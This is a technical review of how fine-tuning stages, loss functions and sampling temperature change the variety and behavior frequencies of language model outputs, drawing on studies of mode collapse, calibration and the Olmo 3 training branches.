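A few simple versions of this guess don't fit. If the service removed duplicate rows, every prompt would keep one copy of each answer, and the models would learn 50 percent. The service might instead train on rescaled probabilities. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM, an alternative loss proposed by Li and colleagues, amounts to this. At its optimum, GEM with a setting of 0.7 would flatten the distribution, turning 80 percent into about 73 percent (k = 0.7). Rescaling in the other direction would sharpen it, but with the same k for every coin, and the observed values are about 1.8 and 2.5.

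Gradient clipping, a common way to limit the size of training updates, could also cause sharpening. Rare answers produce the largest updates because the model gives them low probability, so a limit weakens them the most. Suppose each example's update is capped at 0.2, and let q be the model's probability for the more common side of the coin. For an 80 percent coin, the updates balance when 0.8(1 − q) = 0.2 × 0.2, so q rises to 95 percent. The same cap would take a 70 percent coin to 91 percent, well above the observed 82, so this exact version doesn't fit. Real training also clips the combined gradient of a batch, not each example's gradient. Still, clipping can produce an unintended overshoot of roughly the right size.

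Results from another task in the same paper make a general fault in the service less likely. GPT-3.5 models trained for one epoch on 6,000 documents, each using one of two arithmetic functions picked at random. They reproduced this mixture almost perfectly. An even mixture can't reveal sharpening toward a majority, but it would have revealed a strong tendency to settle on one function.

### Open models

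Nobody seems to have published a replication of the coins task on an open model with known training code. Treutlein and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 3, but only on a task about the parity of sums. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) used LoRA adapters on two of the other tasks, locations and functions. Models with adapters in every layer had negligible performance on tests of whether they could use what they had learned, while an adapter in a single layer often worked. Such details can evidently change what a model learns, and customers of a fine-tuning service usually can't see or control them.

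The most similar experiments on open models came closer to matching the training frequencies. In the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a character that supplied 80 percent of the transcripts appeared in 78 percent of responses after SFT, whereas the models in the coin experiment would have produced it about 97 percent of the time. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues trained 12 open models on numbers freshly sampled from stated distributions, which brought most of the models closer to the requested frequencies. These results make it hard to treat the coin experiment as evidence that SFT sharpens frequencies in general. They don't explain why the coin models overshot, because the tasks, models and training settings all differ.

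### When each prompt has only one response

The coin-flip data included different responses to the same prompt, whereas developers usually collect only one response per prompt. With only one, Li and colleagues point out, cross-entropy keeps moving probability to the observed answer until the alternatives have practically none. They present this as a limitation of cross-entropy, but it depends just as much on the data, because a different response to the same prompt would move some probability back to the alternatives.

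If 70 percent of the training answers hedge, a model can memorize which questions got a hedge. How often it hedges on new questions then depends on how it combines what it memorized. The table gives four simplified possibilities, assuming hedges occurred at random in the data.

| How the model treats a new question | Average hedging rate if it memorized each answer to 99% | To 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
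| Copies the most similar training question | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| Averages the probabilities of many similar questions | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| Follows the majority of the five most similar questions | 83.0% | 83.6% |
| Averages the log odds of many similar questions | 86.3% | 94.1% |

The top two rows have the same average, but only averaging probabilities gives a rate of about 70 percent on each question. The bottom row is the most worrying for a developer who trains for many epochs, because more memorization raises the rate on new questions even though the data haven't changed. Real networks combine raw scores before turning them into probabilities, so something like this is plausible, but no network follows any of these rules exactly.

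### Repeated epochs and overconfidence

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) shows that memorizing one answer per prompt can make a model overconfident on new prompts. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition math problems, each with one final answer and no reasoning, and tested it on 500 others. The table shows the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer among several samples.

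| Epochs | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training improved the first answer but made additional samples much less useful. If the final model had solved every problem with the same 7.4 percent probability, 16 samples would have included a correct answer for 71 percent of problems. The actual figure was 22.9 percent, so on most problems the model's probability of a correct answer was far below the average. Chen and colleagues also measured, on the test problems, the probability of the answer the model reached by choosing the most likely token at every step. This probability rose steadily during training, but only a small portion of the highly confident answers were correct.

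The researchers saw the same pattern with a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the model. Easy problems seemed to contribute most to the effect. Near the end of the first epoch, training on more problems from the easiest level already worsened the results with many samples.

This experiment started from a base model, so overconfidence after SFT doesn't require prior RLHF. It doesn't replicate the coin-flip result, though, because its training data had no 70 percent frequency for the model to match. Each problem had a correct answer, and the data included only one answer per problem.

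Other studies of repeated training had mixed results. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also found overconfidence in heavily memorized models. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared calibration at the first and final epochs across 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure. Calibration got worse in 110 of them, but only two of those declines were statistically significant. Calibration could still change considerably from one epoch to the next, so when a developer stops training may matter even without an overall trend.

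Memorization can also be useful. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained on long chains of reasoning kept improving until they had almost fully memorized their training data. They finished only 24 percent of their responses after one epoch, compared with about 89 percent after 32 epochs. A developer may therefore have good reasons to repeat the data many times, but can't tell from accuracy alone whether the rate of some incidental behavior has drifted.

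### Sports teams

Fine-tuning for several epochs can also make answers more varied. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, for four epochs. Every example asked "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 98 answers from coastal US states and the other on 99 from the South.

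Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative, and asked both to rate, from 0 to 9, their agreement with nine political positions. The original model put more than 95 percent of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers more widely, and their answers were similar, with no clear political lean. On support for gay marriage, for example, the original model almost always answered 9, while both fine-tuned models occasionally answered 1.

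Some of this extra variety may be noise. The coastal model once explained a rating of 9 for abortion rights by writing "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests the models may have lost some of their ability to give consistent answers, or may have learned to express opinions where the original model denied having any.

The form of the data suggests another explanation. The dataset has one prompt with 98 answers, whereas datasets usually have one answer per prompt. A model that matched this dataset would give each answer a probability of about 1 percent, so training pushed strongly toward variety on that prompt, and the variety may have spread to other questions that call for a short opinion. Terry didn't compare the frequencies of the team names with the training data, so the study shows that SFT can spread answers out relative to the starting model, but not whether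 the models matched or overshot their data.

### A comparison that would isolate the cause

Researchers could repeat the coins task, which takes little compute, on an open model family that includes both a base and a chat version. They would train both versions with the same published code on coins with rates of 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, and record the exact probability of each answer after every epoch. They would repeat the runs with several learning rates and batch sizes, and with clipping on and off.

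They would also build a second dataset to test whether the number of responses per prompt matters. It would have the same overall ratios, but each of many reworded prompts would appear with only one outcome. They would then test both sets of models on new rewordings.

| Result | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| The chat model overshoots and the base model matches | Collapse inherited from the starting model |
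| Neither overshoots | OpenAI's procedure, or something specific to its models |
| Both overshoot, by an amount that changes with the learning rate, batch size or clipping | The optimization settings |
| Both match when prompts have both outcomes, but overshoot when each has one | Memorized answers carrying over to new prompts |

The comparison between base and chat models should come first, because it bears on both of Treutlein and colleagues' guesses. Recording the training loss would also help. If a model's loss on 80 percent coins falls to about 0.5, the minimum cross-entropy, and then climbs while k rises above 1, the training procedure is moving the model away from that minimum, and the loss function itself cannot be the cause.

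## At which stage of training models lose variety

Treutlein and colleagues suspected that RLHF had made their chat models prone to overshoot before supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which stage of training makes a model's answers less varied. The argument began with a mistake about how OpenAI had trained one of its models.

### A favorite random number

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) is a post by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. It compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model that follows instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer, in nearly the same words, even at a temperature of 1. It often gave individual tokens a probability above 99 percent. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at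 1.9 the replies soon became incoherent.

When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. The number that text-davinci-002 favored changed with the prompt, and the probability of that number ranged from about 10 to 70 percent. But the model could still produce a fairly flat distribution when the prompt imitated a Python session.

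Janus first suspected that the model had overfitted to examples of even-handed answers to controversial questions. That didn't seem to explain why a story in the style of an internet forum, about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot, kept ending with the narrator leaving, since such stories were probably rare in the fine-tuning data. Janus therefore attributed the behavior to RLHF in the post's original title. Janus also reasoned that supervised training with a cross-entropy loss should produce calibrated probabilities, so unfounded confidence seemed to come from reinforcement learning.

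*Mysteries of mode collapse* wrongly attributed text-davinci-002's loss of variety to RLHF. Janus added a correction after several credible sources said that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on the model. In the comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a reader pointed to OpenAI's new description of the method it had used, FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model responses that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

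But this doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning sharpened anything. Jan Leike of OpenAI told another commenter that the highly rated responses came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If those models already favored 97, text-davinci-002 may only have reproduced that preference.

Keeping only top-rated responses also changes the frequencies before training starts. Suppose a model hedges half the time, and labelers give the top rating to 35 percent of its hedged answers and 15 percent of the others. Then 70 percent of the remaining answers are hedged, and a model that matches that rate will also hedge 70 percent of the time. The labelers' preference therefore changes the rate even when all the training is supervised.

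### The follow-up

A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and with code-davinci-002, the base model for both. The preference for 97 didn't appear in the RLHF model. On two new prompts that imitated a Python session and a command line, none of the three models was consistently narrower than the others. The forum story was also a poor example, because the original davinci, which had no fine-tuning, made the narrator leave in six of ten completions at a temperature of 0.3.

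The researchers said they knew of no strong reason for RLHF to cause more mode collapse than supervised fine-tuning. They suggested that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's variety close to the base model's. But with the usual small penalty coefficient β, the optimum still turns a modest preference into near-certainty, which weakens this argument. They also acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after they wrote the post, showed worse calibration after RLHF.

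One commenter objected that the post measured the wrong thing. In their experience, text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002. A model can have many options for its next word and still produce similar text every time, so measuring the entropy of a single token may miss the loss of variety entirely.

O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a series of models in a controlled setup and measured variety after each step, separately for next-token predictions and for whole responses. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two measures differently, so the stage at which models lose variety depends partly on how variety is measured. Karouzos and colleagues cite the work for attributing the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that it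 mainly covered the smaller models of one family, Pythia, so its ranking of the stages may not carry over to current models. Variety in whole responses matters more for behavior rates, because a model that always hedges can still have varied tokens if it words the hedge in many ways.

### Three branches of Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers released the training data and the version of the model from the end of each training stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could follow three branches from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

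The Think branch began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, all written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The Instruct branch started from the Think model after SFT. It trained on another 2.2 million examples, without step-by-step reasoning and from a wider range of sources, before DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero branch consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

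The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from math and coding to stories and contested values. Their main measure was semantic diversity, the average distance between numerical representations of the responses' meanings. They also measured variety in wording, how much the responses contradicted one another, and the effective number of distinct responses. The table shows semantic diversity after each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

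| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while Instruct had its sharpest drop at DPO. Instruct started from a Think model that was already down to 38 percent, and this second round of SFT raised variety to 62 percent. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader mix of sources is the likely reason, though they caution that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

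Other stages also restored variety on particular tasks, so none of these methods always narrows a model. Reinforcement learning raised Think's diversity on most tasks, by as much as 11 points on one set of news summaries. DPO raised Instruct's diversity on grade-school math by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37 points.

The 93 percent for RL-Zero is weaker evidence in favor of reinforcement learning than it looks, because most of these models had changed little. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. One RL-Zero model did improve at coding, from 1.6 to 66.5 percent of problems solved on a standard test. Its overall variety was slightly above the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied than the base model's correct programs.

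### Why the order of stages matters

The variety lost at each training stage, measured in percentage points, depends partly on how much was left to lose. If a behavior appears in 70 percent of responses, two independent responses differ in whether they show it 42 percent of the time. Squaring the odds (k = 2) raises the rate to 84.5 percent, and two responses then differ 26 percent of the time, a drop of 16 points. The same sharpening applied to a behavior with a rate of 99 percent lowers the chance of a difference from 2 percent to 0.02 percent, a drop of only 2 points.

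DPO reduced Think's variety by 4 points and Instruct's by 23. Relative to the variety each model had before DPO, the drops are about 11 percent and 37 percent, a smaller gap but still a large one. Karouzos and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that once a model has collapsed, the chosen and rejected responses are both close to what it would write anyway, so DPO changes it less. If Olmo 3's developers had run DPO first, it might have appeared responsible for most of the loss in both branches.

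Other studies disagree, and this could partly explain why. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured variety in an earlier 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, using ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and found a drop at every stage, including the final reinforcement learning. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks made the first answer more accurate but quickly reduced the chance that at least one of several samples was correct. Reinforcement learning afterward didn't reverse that reduction.

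Klypa and Cherednichenko trained six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on a standard set of instructions, using only supervised fine-tuning. On two writing benchmarks, responses to the same prompt overlapped more after training in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception involved Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained and whose responses overlapped unusually heavily before the experiment. Supervised fine-tuning alone can therefore make a model's responses less varied than they were before it.

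### Fewer meanings, more words

Semantic diversity also doesn't measure how often a model shows a behavior. On story prompts, Think's stories became more similar in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20) but more varied in wording (from 0.23 to 0.80).

The results on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, bear more directly on opinions and hedging. Both Think and Instruct kept only 22 percent of the base model's semantic diversity. On the contradiction measure, where 1 is neutral and values above 1 mean that responses contradict one another on balance, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers were much more alike than the base model's, yet they apparently disagreed about as often. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected a range of views or incoherence. Either way, a large fall in semantic diversity doesn't imply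 an equally large change in how often a model takes each side.

Some of the lost variety also consisted of mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct responses, less than 10 percent of the narrowing remained on one coding test, roughly 60 percent on math, and 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions. A model trained on mostly correct examples should make fewer mistakes if it matches them, so this part of the loss isn't evidence of sharpening.

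To test whether reasoning before answering caused the collapse, the researchers also made the Think models answer immediately. They conclude that this didn't restore variety, which is true for most tasks, but in their detailed results semantic diversity roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks. The summaries also became much worse, so the added variety may not have been worth having.

### Data that are narrower than the base model

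Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, offer a diagnosis that doesn't require sharpening at all. Fine-tuning data usually cover a much narrower range of content than pretraining text, and a model that learns them well takes on that narrowness. They separate what a response is about, z, from how the model writes it:

P(response | prompt) = Σ R(z | prompt) · Q(response | prompt, z)

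Developers mostly want to change Q, so that the model writes more helpfully about any given content. But supervised fine-tuning fits the whole product, so it also replaces the base model's broad R with the narrow R in the fine-tuning data. If nearly all the example stories take place in villages, the trained model will set nearly all its stories in villages.

Springer and colleagues measured variety in stories that base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 wrote from the opening "Once upon a time". Another model labeled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once narrowed the gap between base and instruction-tuned models but didn't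 close it. The comparison can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because the developers of both model families also used preference training.

Their own training runs, which are more informative, showed that the models that best predicted held-out fine-tuning data wrote the least varied stories, and that adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. We would expect this if the models were matching narrow data. If they had been sharpening past their data, their loss on held-out examples should have risen. For instance, a model that sets 95 percent of its stories in villages when the data rate is 70 percent has an average loss 0.32 nats per story higher than one that matches the data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because better predictions of the wording could easily offset an increase of that size in a long story's total loss.

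This result is compatible with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that models moved toward the human level of variety with more training data. Three of their four models started out much less varied than the survey respondents and became more varied as they moved closer to the data, whereas Springer and colleagues' models started out more varied than their data and became less so. Annotation-anchored training, the remedy Springer and colleagues propose, deliberately keeps the base model's range of content instead of matching the range in the data.

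### Separating the two kinds of loss

Entropy gives a simple way to divide up the loss. Writing H for the entropy of the responses to a prompt,

H(base) − H(model) = [H(base) − H(data)] + [H(data) − H(model)]

The first bracket measures how narrow the data are, and the second measures how much further the model narrows, which is positive if the model sharpens. Suppose a base model sets its stories in eight places equally often, which gives 3 bits of entropy. If the fine-tuning data use only two of those places, in a 70/30 split, their entropy is 0.88 bits.

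| Trained model's split | Total loss of entropy | From narrow data | From sharpening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70/30 | 2.12 bits | 2.12 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 2.71 bits | 2.12 | 0.59 |

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model shows only the total change in entropy. The 71 percent loss in the top row would look like severe mode collapse, even though the model matched its training data exactly.

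Machine-written training data can be less varied than human-written data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and language model answers to the same set of about 15,000 questions. The machine answers were longer but less varied in wording, scoring 79.6 on a diversity scale where the human answers scored 89.2. The two sets differed only slightly in variety of meaning. The machine answers were generated at a temperature of 0.7, which by itself turns a 70 percent preference for one token into 77 percent. A student model that learned from such data would match the 77 percent, and would therefore look sharpened when compared with the teacher's original probabilities.

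They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the different sets of answers and used the original model to measure how unpredictable the resulting responses were. This measure, called perplexity, is 1 when a response is completely predictable.

| Fine-tuning data for the 8-billion-parameter model | Perplexity of its responses |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.30 |
| Answers from one model | 1.26 |
| Answers from four models | 1.38 |
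| Human answers | 2.68 |

The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same order. The training method was the same each time, so the differences must come from the data. But perplexity is an imperfect measure of variety. The single source was always a Llama model, so the original Llama was bound to assign those responses low perplexity, no matter how varied they were.

Imitation of narrow training data may also explain much of Olmo 3's loss of variety. Two models wrote all the reasoning examples for Think, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think reproduced this narrow mixture. Blank and colleagues report that a single model wrote the chosen responses in half of Olmo 3's main preference data, so even the loss at DPO may be partly imitation.

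### Which studies show sharpening?

None of the studies of training stages measured behavior frequencies in both the training data and the model's outputs, so none establishes that a model sharpened the frequencies in its data.

| Study | What it compared the trained model with | Bearing on sharpening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Mysteries of mode collapse* | The older base model | None, since the data are private and may have been narrow |
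| *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* | The base model and a differently trained model | None |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | The same model at other stages | None |
| Karouzos and colleagues | The base model | None directly; broader data restored variety, which suggests matching |
| *I've Seen How This Goes* | The same model at other stages | None |
| *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* | Earlier points in training, and correct answers | Shows concentration on new questions, but not relative to a data rate |
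| Klypa and Cherednichenko | The base model | Weak and indirect |
| Springer and colleagues | The base model, and held-out fine-tuning data through the loss | Suggests matching of narrow data |
| Schaffelder and Gatt | Models trained on other versions of the data | Suggests matching |

Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that models neglect rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, which would be sharpening, because training with focal loss makes outputs more varied. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. But it isn't a proper scoring rule, and the predictions that minimize it are more even than the data. With its strength parameter γ set to 2, a model trained on a 70/30 split would minimize the loss by giving the more common option a probability of about 58 percent. Focal loss is therefore expected to increase variety even if ordinary training matches the data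 perfectly.

Olmo 3 would allow a direct test of whether the Think model copied or sharpened its training data, because the models that generated that data, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, are open. Researchers could ask both models the same new questions many times, using the settings that produced the training data, and pool the answers in the proportions that Think learned from. They would then sample Think after SFT at a temperature of 1, rather than the 0.6 that Karouzos and colleagues used. If Think's answers were as varied as the pool, the 62-point loss would be faithful copying, but any shortfall in variety relative to the pool would be sharpening.

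## How sampling temperature changes the rate that users see

A model that has matched its training data can still show users a different rate, because developers often sample at a temperature other than 1. Karouzos and colleagues, for instance, sampled Olmo 3 at 0.6. A temperature of T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a single token decides whether a response hedges, then

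odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Temperature therefore acts as a sharpening exponent of 1/T, so if training produced an exponent of k, users see an exponent of k/T. A model that hedges 70 percent of the time at T = 1 will hedge 77 percent of the time at T = 0.7, 84.5 percent at T = 0.5, 98.6 percent at T = 0.2 and always at T = 0.

Raising the temperature could, in principle, undo the sharpening. A temperature of about 1.8 would bring the 82 percent in the coin-flip experiment back to 70 percent. But the coins with an 80 percent bias would need about 2.5, so no single temperature would correct both.

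Other sampling settings can remove a rare behavior altogether. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches p. With p = 0.9, a 70/30 choice between two tokens is unchanged, but a 95/5 choice becomes 100/0. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that low temperatures and small values of p both prune rare events from generated text.

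### Why the majority can lose

A low temperature favors the most likely token, which may not belong to the more common behavior. In the earlier example, seven hedged answers have a probability of 10 percent each and one flat answer has 30 percent. If each answer starts with a different token, a temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales these probabilities, so the model hedges about 44 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, and at a temperature of 0 it never hedges.

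If a behavior has a total probability of p, split evenly over n openings, and the alternative has only one opening, then

odds at temperature T = n^(1 − 1/T) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

The first factor penalizes variety, more strongly as the temperature falls. The second is the ordinary sharpening. In the example, the two cancel at T = 0.56, and at lower temperatures the flat answer is more common.

A low temperature can reduce a majority behavior even more when the behavior, such as hedging, can appear anywhere in a response. Suppose a response has ten points at which the model might add a caveat, each with an independent probability of 11.3 percent. At least one caveat then appears in 70 percent of responses. But at each point the model is more likely to omit the caveat, and a low temperature makes omission even more likely.

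| Temperature | One token decides | Seven hedged openings, one flat | Ten chances to hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60.4% | 80.2% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 77.0% | 59.3% | 40.3% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 43.8% | 15.0% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All three models match a data rate of 70 percent at T = 1, so neither the data rate nor the model's rate is enough to predict whether a lower temperature will make the behavior more or less frequent. The middle column may be relevant to refusals, which often start with a stock phrase. If a model at T = 1 refuses a borderline request 30 percent of the time, always with the same opening, and divides its other answers evenly among seven openings, halving the temperature would raise the refusal rate to 56 percent.

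### Single tokens and whole responses

The result changes if all seven hedged answers start with "It" and differ only afterward, while the flat answer starts with "Yes". The eight responses have the same probabilities as before, but temperature now acts on a 70/30 choice between "It" and "Yes". At T = 0.5, the model hedges 84.5 percent of the time instead of 44 percent. At T = 0, it always starts with "It" and gives a hedged answer, even though each hedged answer has a probability of 10 percent and the flat answer has 30 percent.

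Sharpening whole responses gives 44 percent in both cases, because it ignores where the responses diverge. Karan and Du prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two operations are different. Under whole-response sharpening, the weight of a first token is

p(token)^(1/T) × Σ p(ending | token)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the ways the response could continue. Ordinary temperature uses only the first factor. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes the second as a correction for future text, which disappears at the last token. At T = 0.5, that correction is the collision probability of the endings. It is 1/7 for "It" and 1 for "Yes", so the weights are 0.49 × 1/7 = 0.07 and 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, which again gives 44 percent. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) puts the general rule in terms of entropy: compared with temperature, whole-response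 sharpening favors tokens whose continuations are more predictable.

Sharpening the distribution over whole responses is hard at sampling time. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating a response from a random point and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its likelihood. Preference fine-tuning, however, acts on whole responses. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe raises the reference model's response probabilities to a power γ, and γ = 2 would turn the 70 percent in this example into 44 percent. A temperature of 0.5 applies the same exponent to each token's probabilities instead, and would turn it into 84.5 percent.

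### When the gap is too wide

Low temperatures sharpen a model's choices, but some collapsed models favor certain choices so heavily that raising the temperature doesn't restore variety in practice.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave GPT-4o a sentence about someone drawing a marble blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The model gave "red" a probability of 99.7 percent, but the correct probability is 50.25 percent. Lowering the model's probability to that level would take a sampling temperature of about 570.

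Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked the same model to choose between options with stated probabilities, using 200 separate calls at T = 1 for each set of probabilities. When told to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the model answered A every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B every time, so it was clearly using the instruction. Across six distributions with more than one possible answer, a single option made up more than 94 percent of the answers.

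They also measured the gap in log-probability between the top two options. For the 70/30 instruction it was 14.75 nats, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. A 70/30 split requires a gap of 0.85 nats, which would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting B would still appear in only about 0.06 percent of answers. Even without the limit, a temperature of 17 would give so much probability to the rest of the vocabulary that the model would rarely answer A or B. Surprisingly, asking for a mixture widened the gap, which was only 6.5 nats without the instruction.

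On real survey questions, a higher temperature brought the model's answers only slightly closer to people's. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 13 opinion questions as 100 different people, and compared the distribution of its answers with that of human answers. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the total variation distance between the two from 48 to 46 percentage points. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the question reduced it to 37.

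Some models were less extreme. GPT-5.4 chose the likelier option in 77 percent of calls on the 70/30 task, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B came within 2 points of the target. On average, though, chat models did worse than their base models in all three families the researchers compared. In the OLMo 2 family, the average distance from the target rose from 24 points for the base model to 32 after SFT, 41 after DPO and 44 after reinforcement learning.

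Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran a similar test on six newer models, with stated probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. When the models reasoned before answering and the two probabilities were unequal, they chose the less likely action in 52 of 14,400 replies. They would have chosen it in about 2,500 if they had followed the stated probabilities exactly.

Foster also varied the temperature for three open models that answered without reasoning, and got three different results:

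- Qwen3.8 27B chose the less likely action 1.6 percent of the time at T = 0.25 and 19.8 percent at T = 1.25. Exact mixing would give 17.3 percent. But its choices were still off by an average of 9.5 points at individual probabilities, so the overall rate looked much better than the rates behind it.
- Gemma 4 31B never chose the less likely action in 23,040 replies, at any temperature from 0.25 to 1.5.
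- Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose it about 37 percent of the time at every temperature, because it favored whichever action the instruction named first, even when that action was supposed to have a probability of 1 percent.

Foster stopped raising the temperature once more than 5 percent of replies were invalid. For Nemotron, this happened at a temperature of 1.25, on a task that required only a single letter.

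Foster's other task was matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the opponent's choice and the other by avoiding a match. An unpredictable player in the matching role should choose each action half the time, even if one of the prizes grows. With the smallest prize, the models chose each action about half the time, but only because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts. Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies when it reasoned before answering, so it chose a given action either 0 or 100 percent of the time on each prompt and 50 percent of the time overall. With the largest prize, all six models chose the action with that prize at least 95 percent of the time, much as people do.

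These two studies test whether a model can follow an instruction about frequencies, not whether it reproduces frequencies from its fine-tuning data. They therefore don't contradict the survey results of Skobelev and colleagues, whose models started out collapsed and came close to the human distribution after SFT. They do suggest that a developer with a collapsed model should retrain it or find another source of randomness rather than adjust the temperature.

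### Randomness from outside the model

Both studies found that models matched the target frequencies much more closely when the randomness came from outside the model. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write down the probabilities, then used ordinary software to sample from them. The results were within 5 points of the target on all five distributions tested. On 100 survey questions, asking for the whole distribution of answers reduced the gap between the model and human figures from 46 points to 22.

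Asking for a list of 20 draws in one reply also gave nearly the right proportions. But the lists had almost the same order every time, so the model was constructing a list with suitable proportions rather than making 20 independent draws.

Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. On the task with stated probabilities, the models used it in nearly every decision, and their average error fell from 15–19 points to 1–3. When Foster instead showed them their own earlier choices, they filled quotas rather than choosing at random each time. Told to choose an action a third of the time, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten decisions. Independent random choices at that rate would do so in about 12.

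The tool helped less reliably in the game, where the models had to decide whether to randomize. Claude Haiku 5.5 drew a number almost every time, and its average error fell from 17 points to 2. Gemma drew one in only 7 percent of decisions with the larger prizes, and its error rose slightly.

### Training on a model's own samples

The effect of temperature can build up when developers train a new model on the outputs of an old one. Suppose each model matches its training data perfectly, and developers sample it at T = 0.7 to produce the next model's training data. After n rounds, the exponent is (1/0.7)^n, which is about 6 when n = 5.

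| Round | One token decides | Seven hedged openings, one flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 2 | 85% | 43% |
| 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 4 | 97% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

Every model in the table has k = 1 relative to its own data, so someone who checked only the training would find nothing wrong. Yet hedging ends up nearly universal in one column and nearly absent in the other.

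Sampling at T = 1 would remove the systematic drift and leave only random variation. With 1,000 examples per round, the rate would move up or down by about 1.4 points each round and take more than a thousand rounds on average to reach 0 or 100 percent. Adding fresh human data also limits the drift. If half of each round's data came from the original source and half from the model at T = 0.7, the one-token rate in the training data would settle at about 78 percent.

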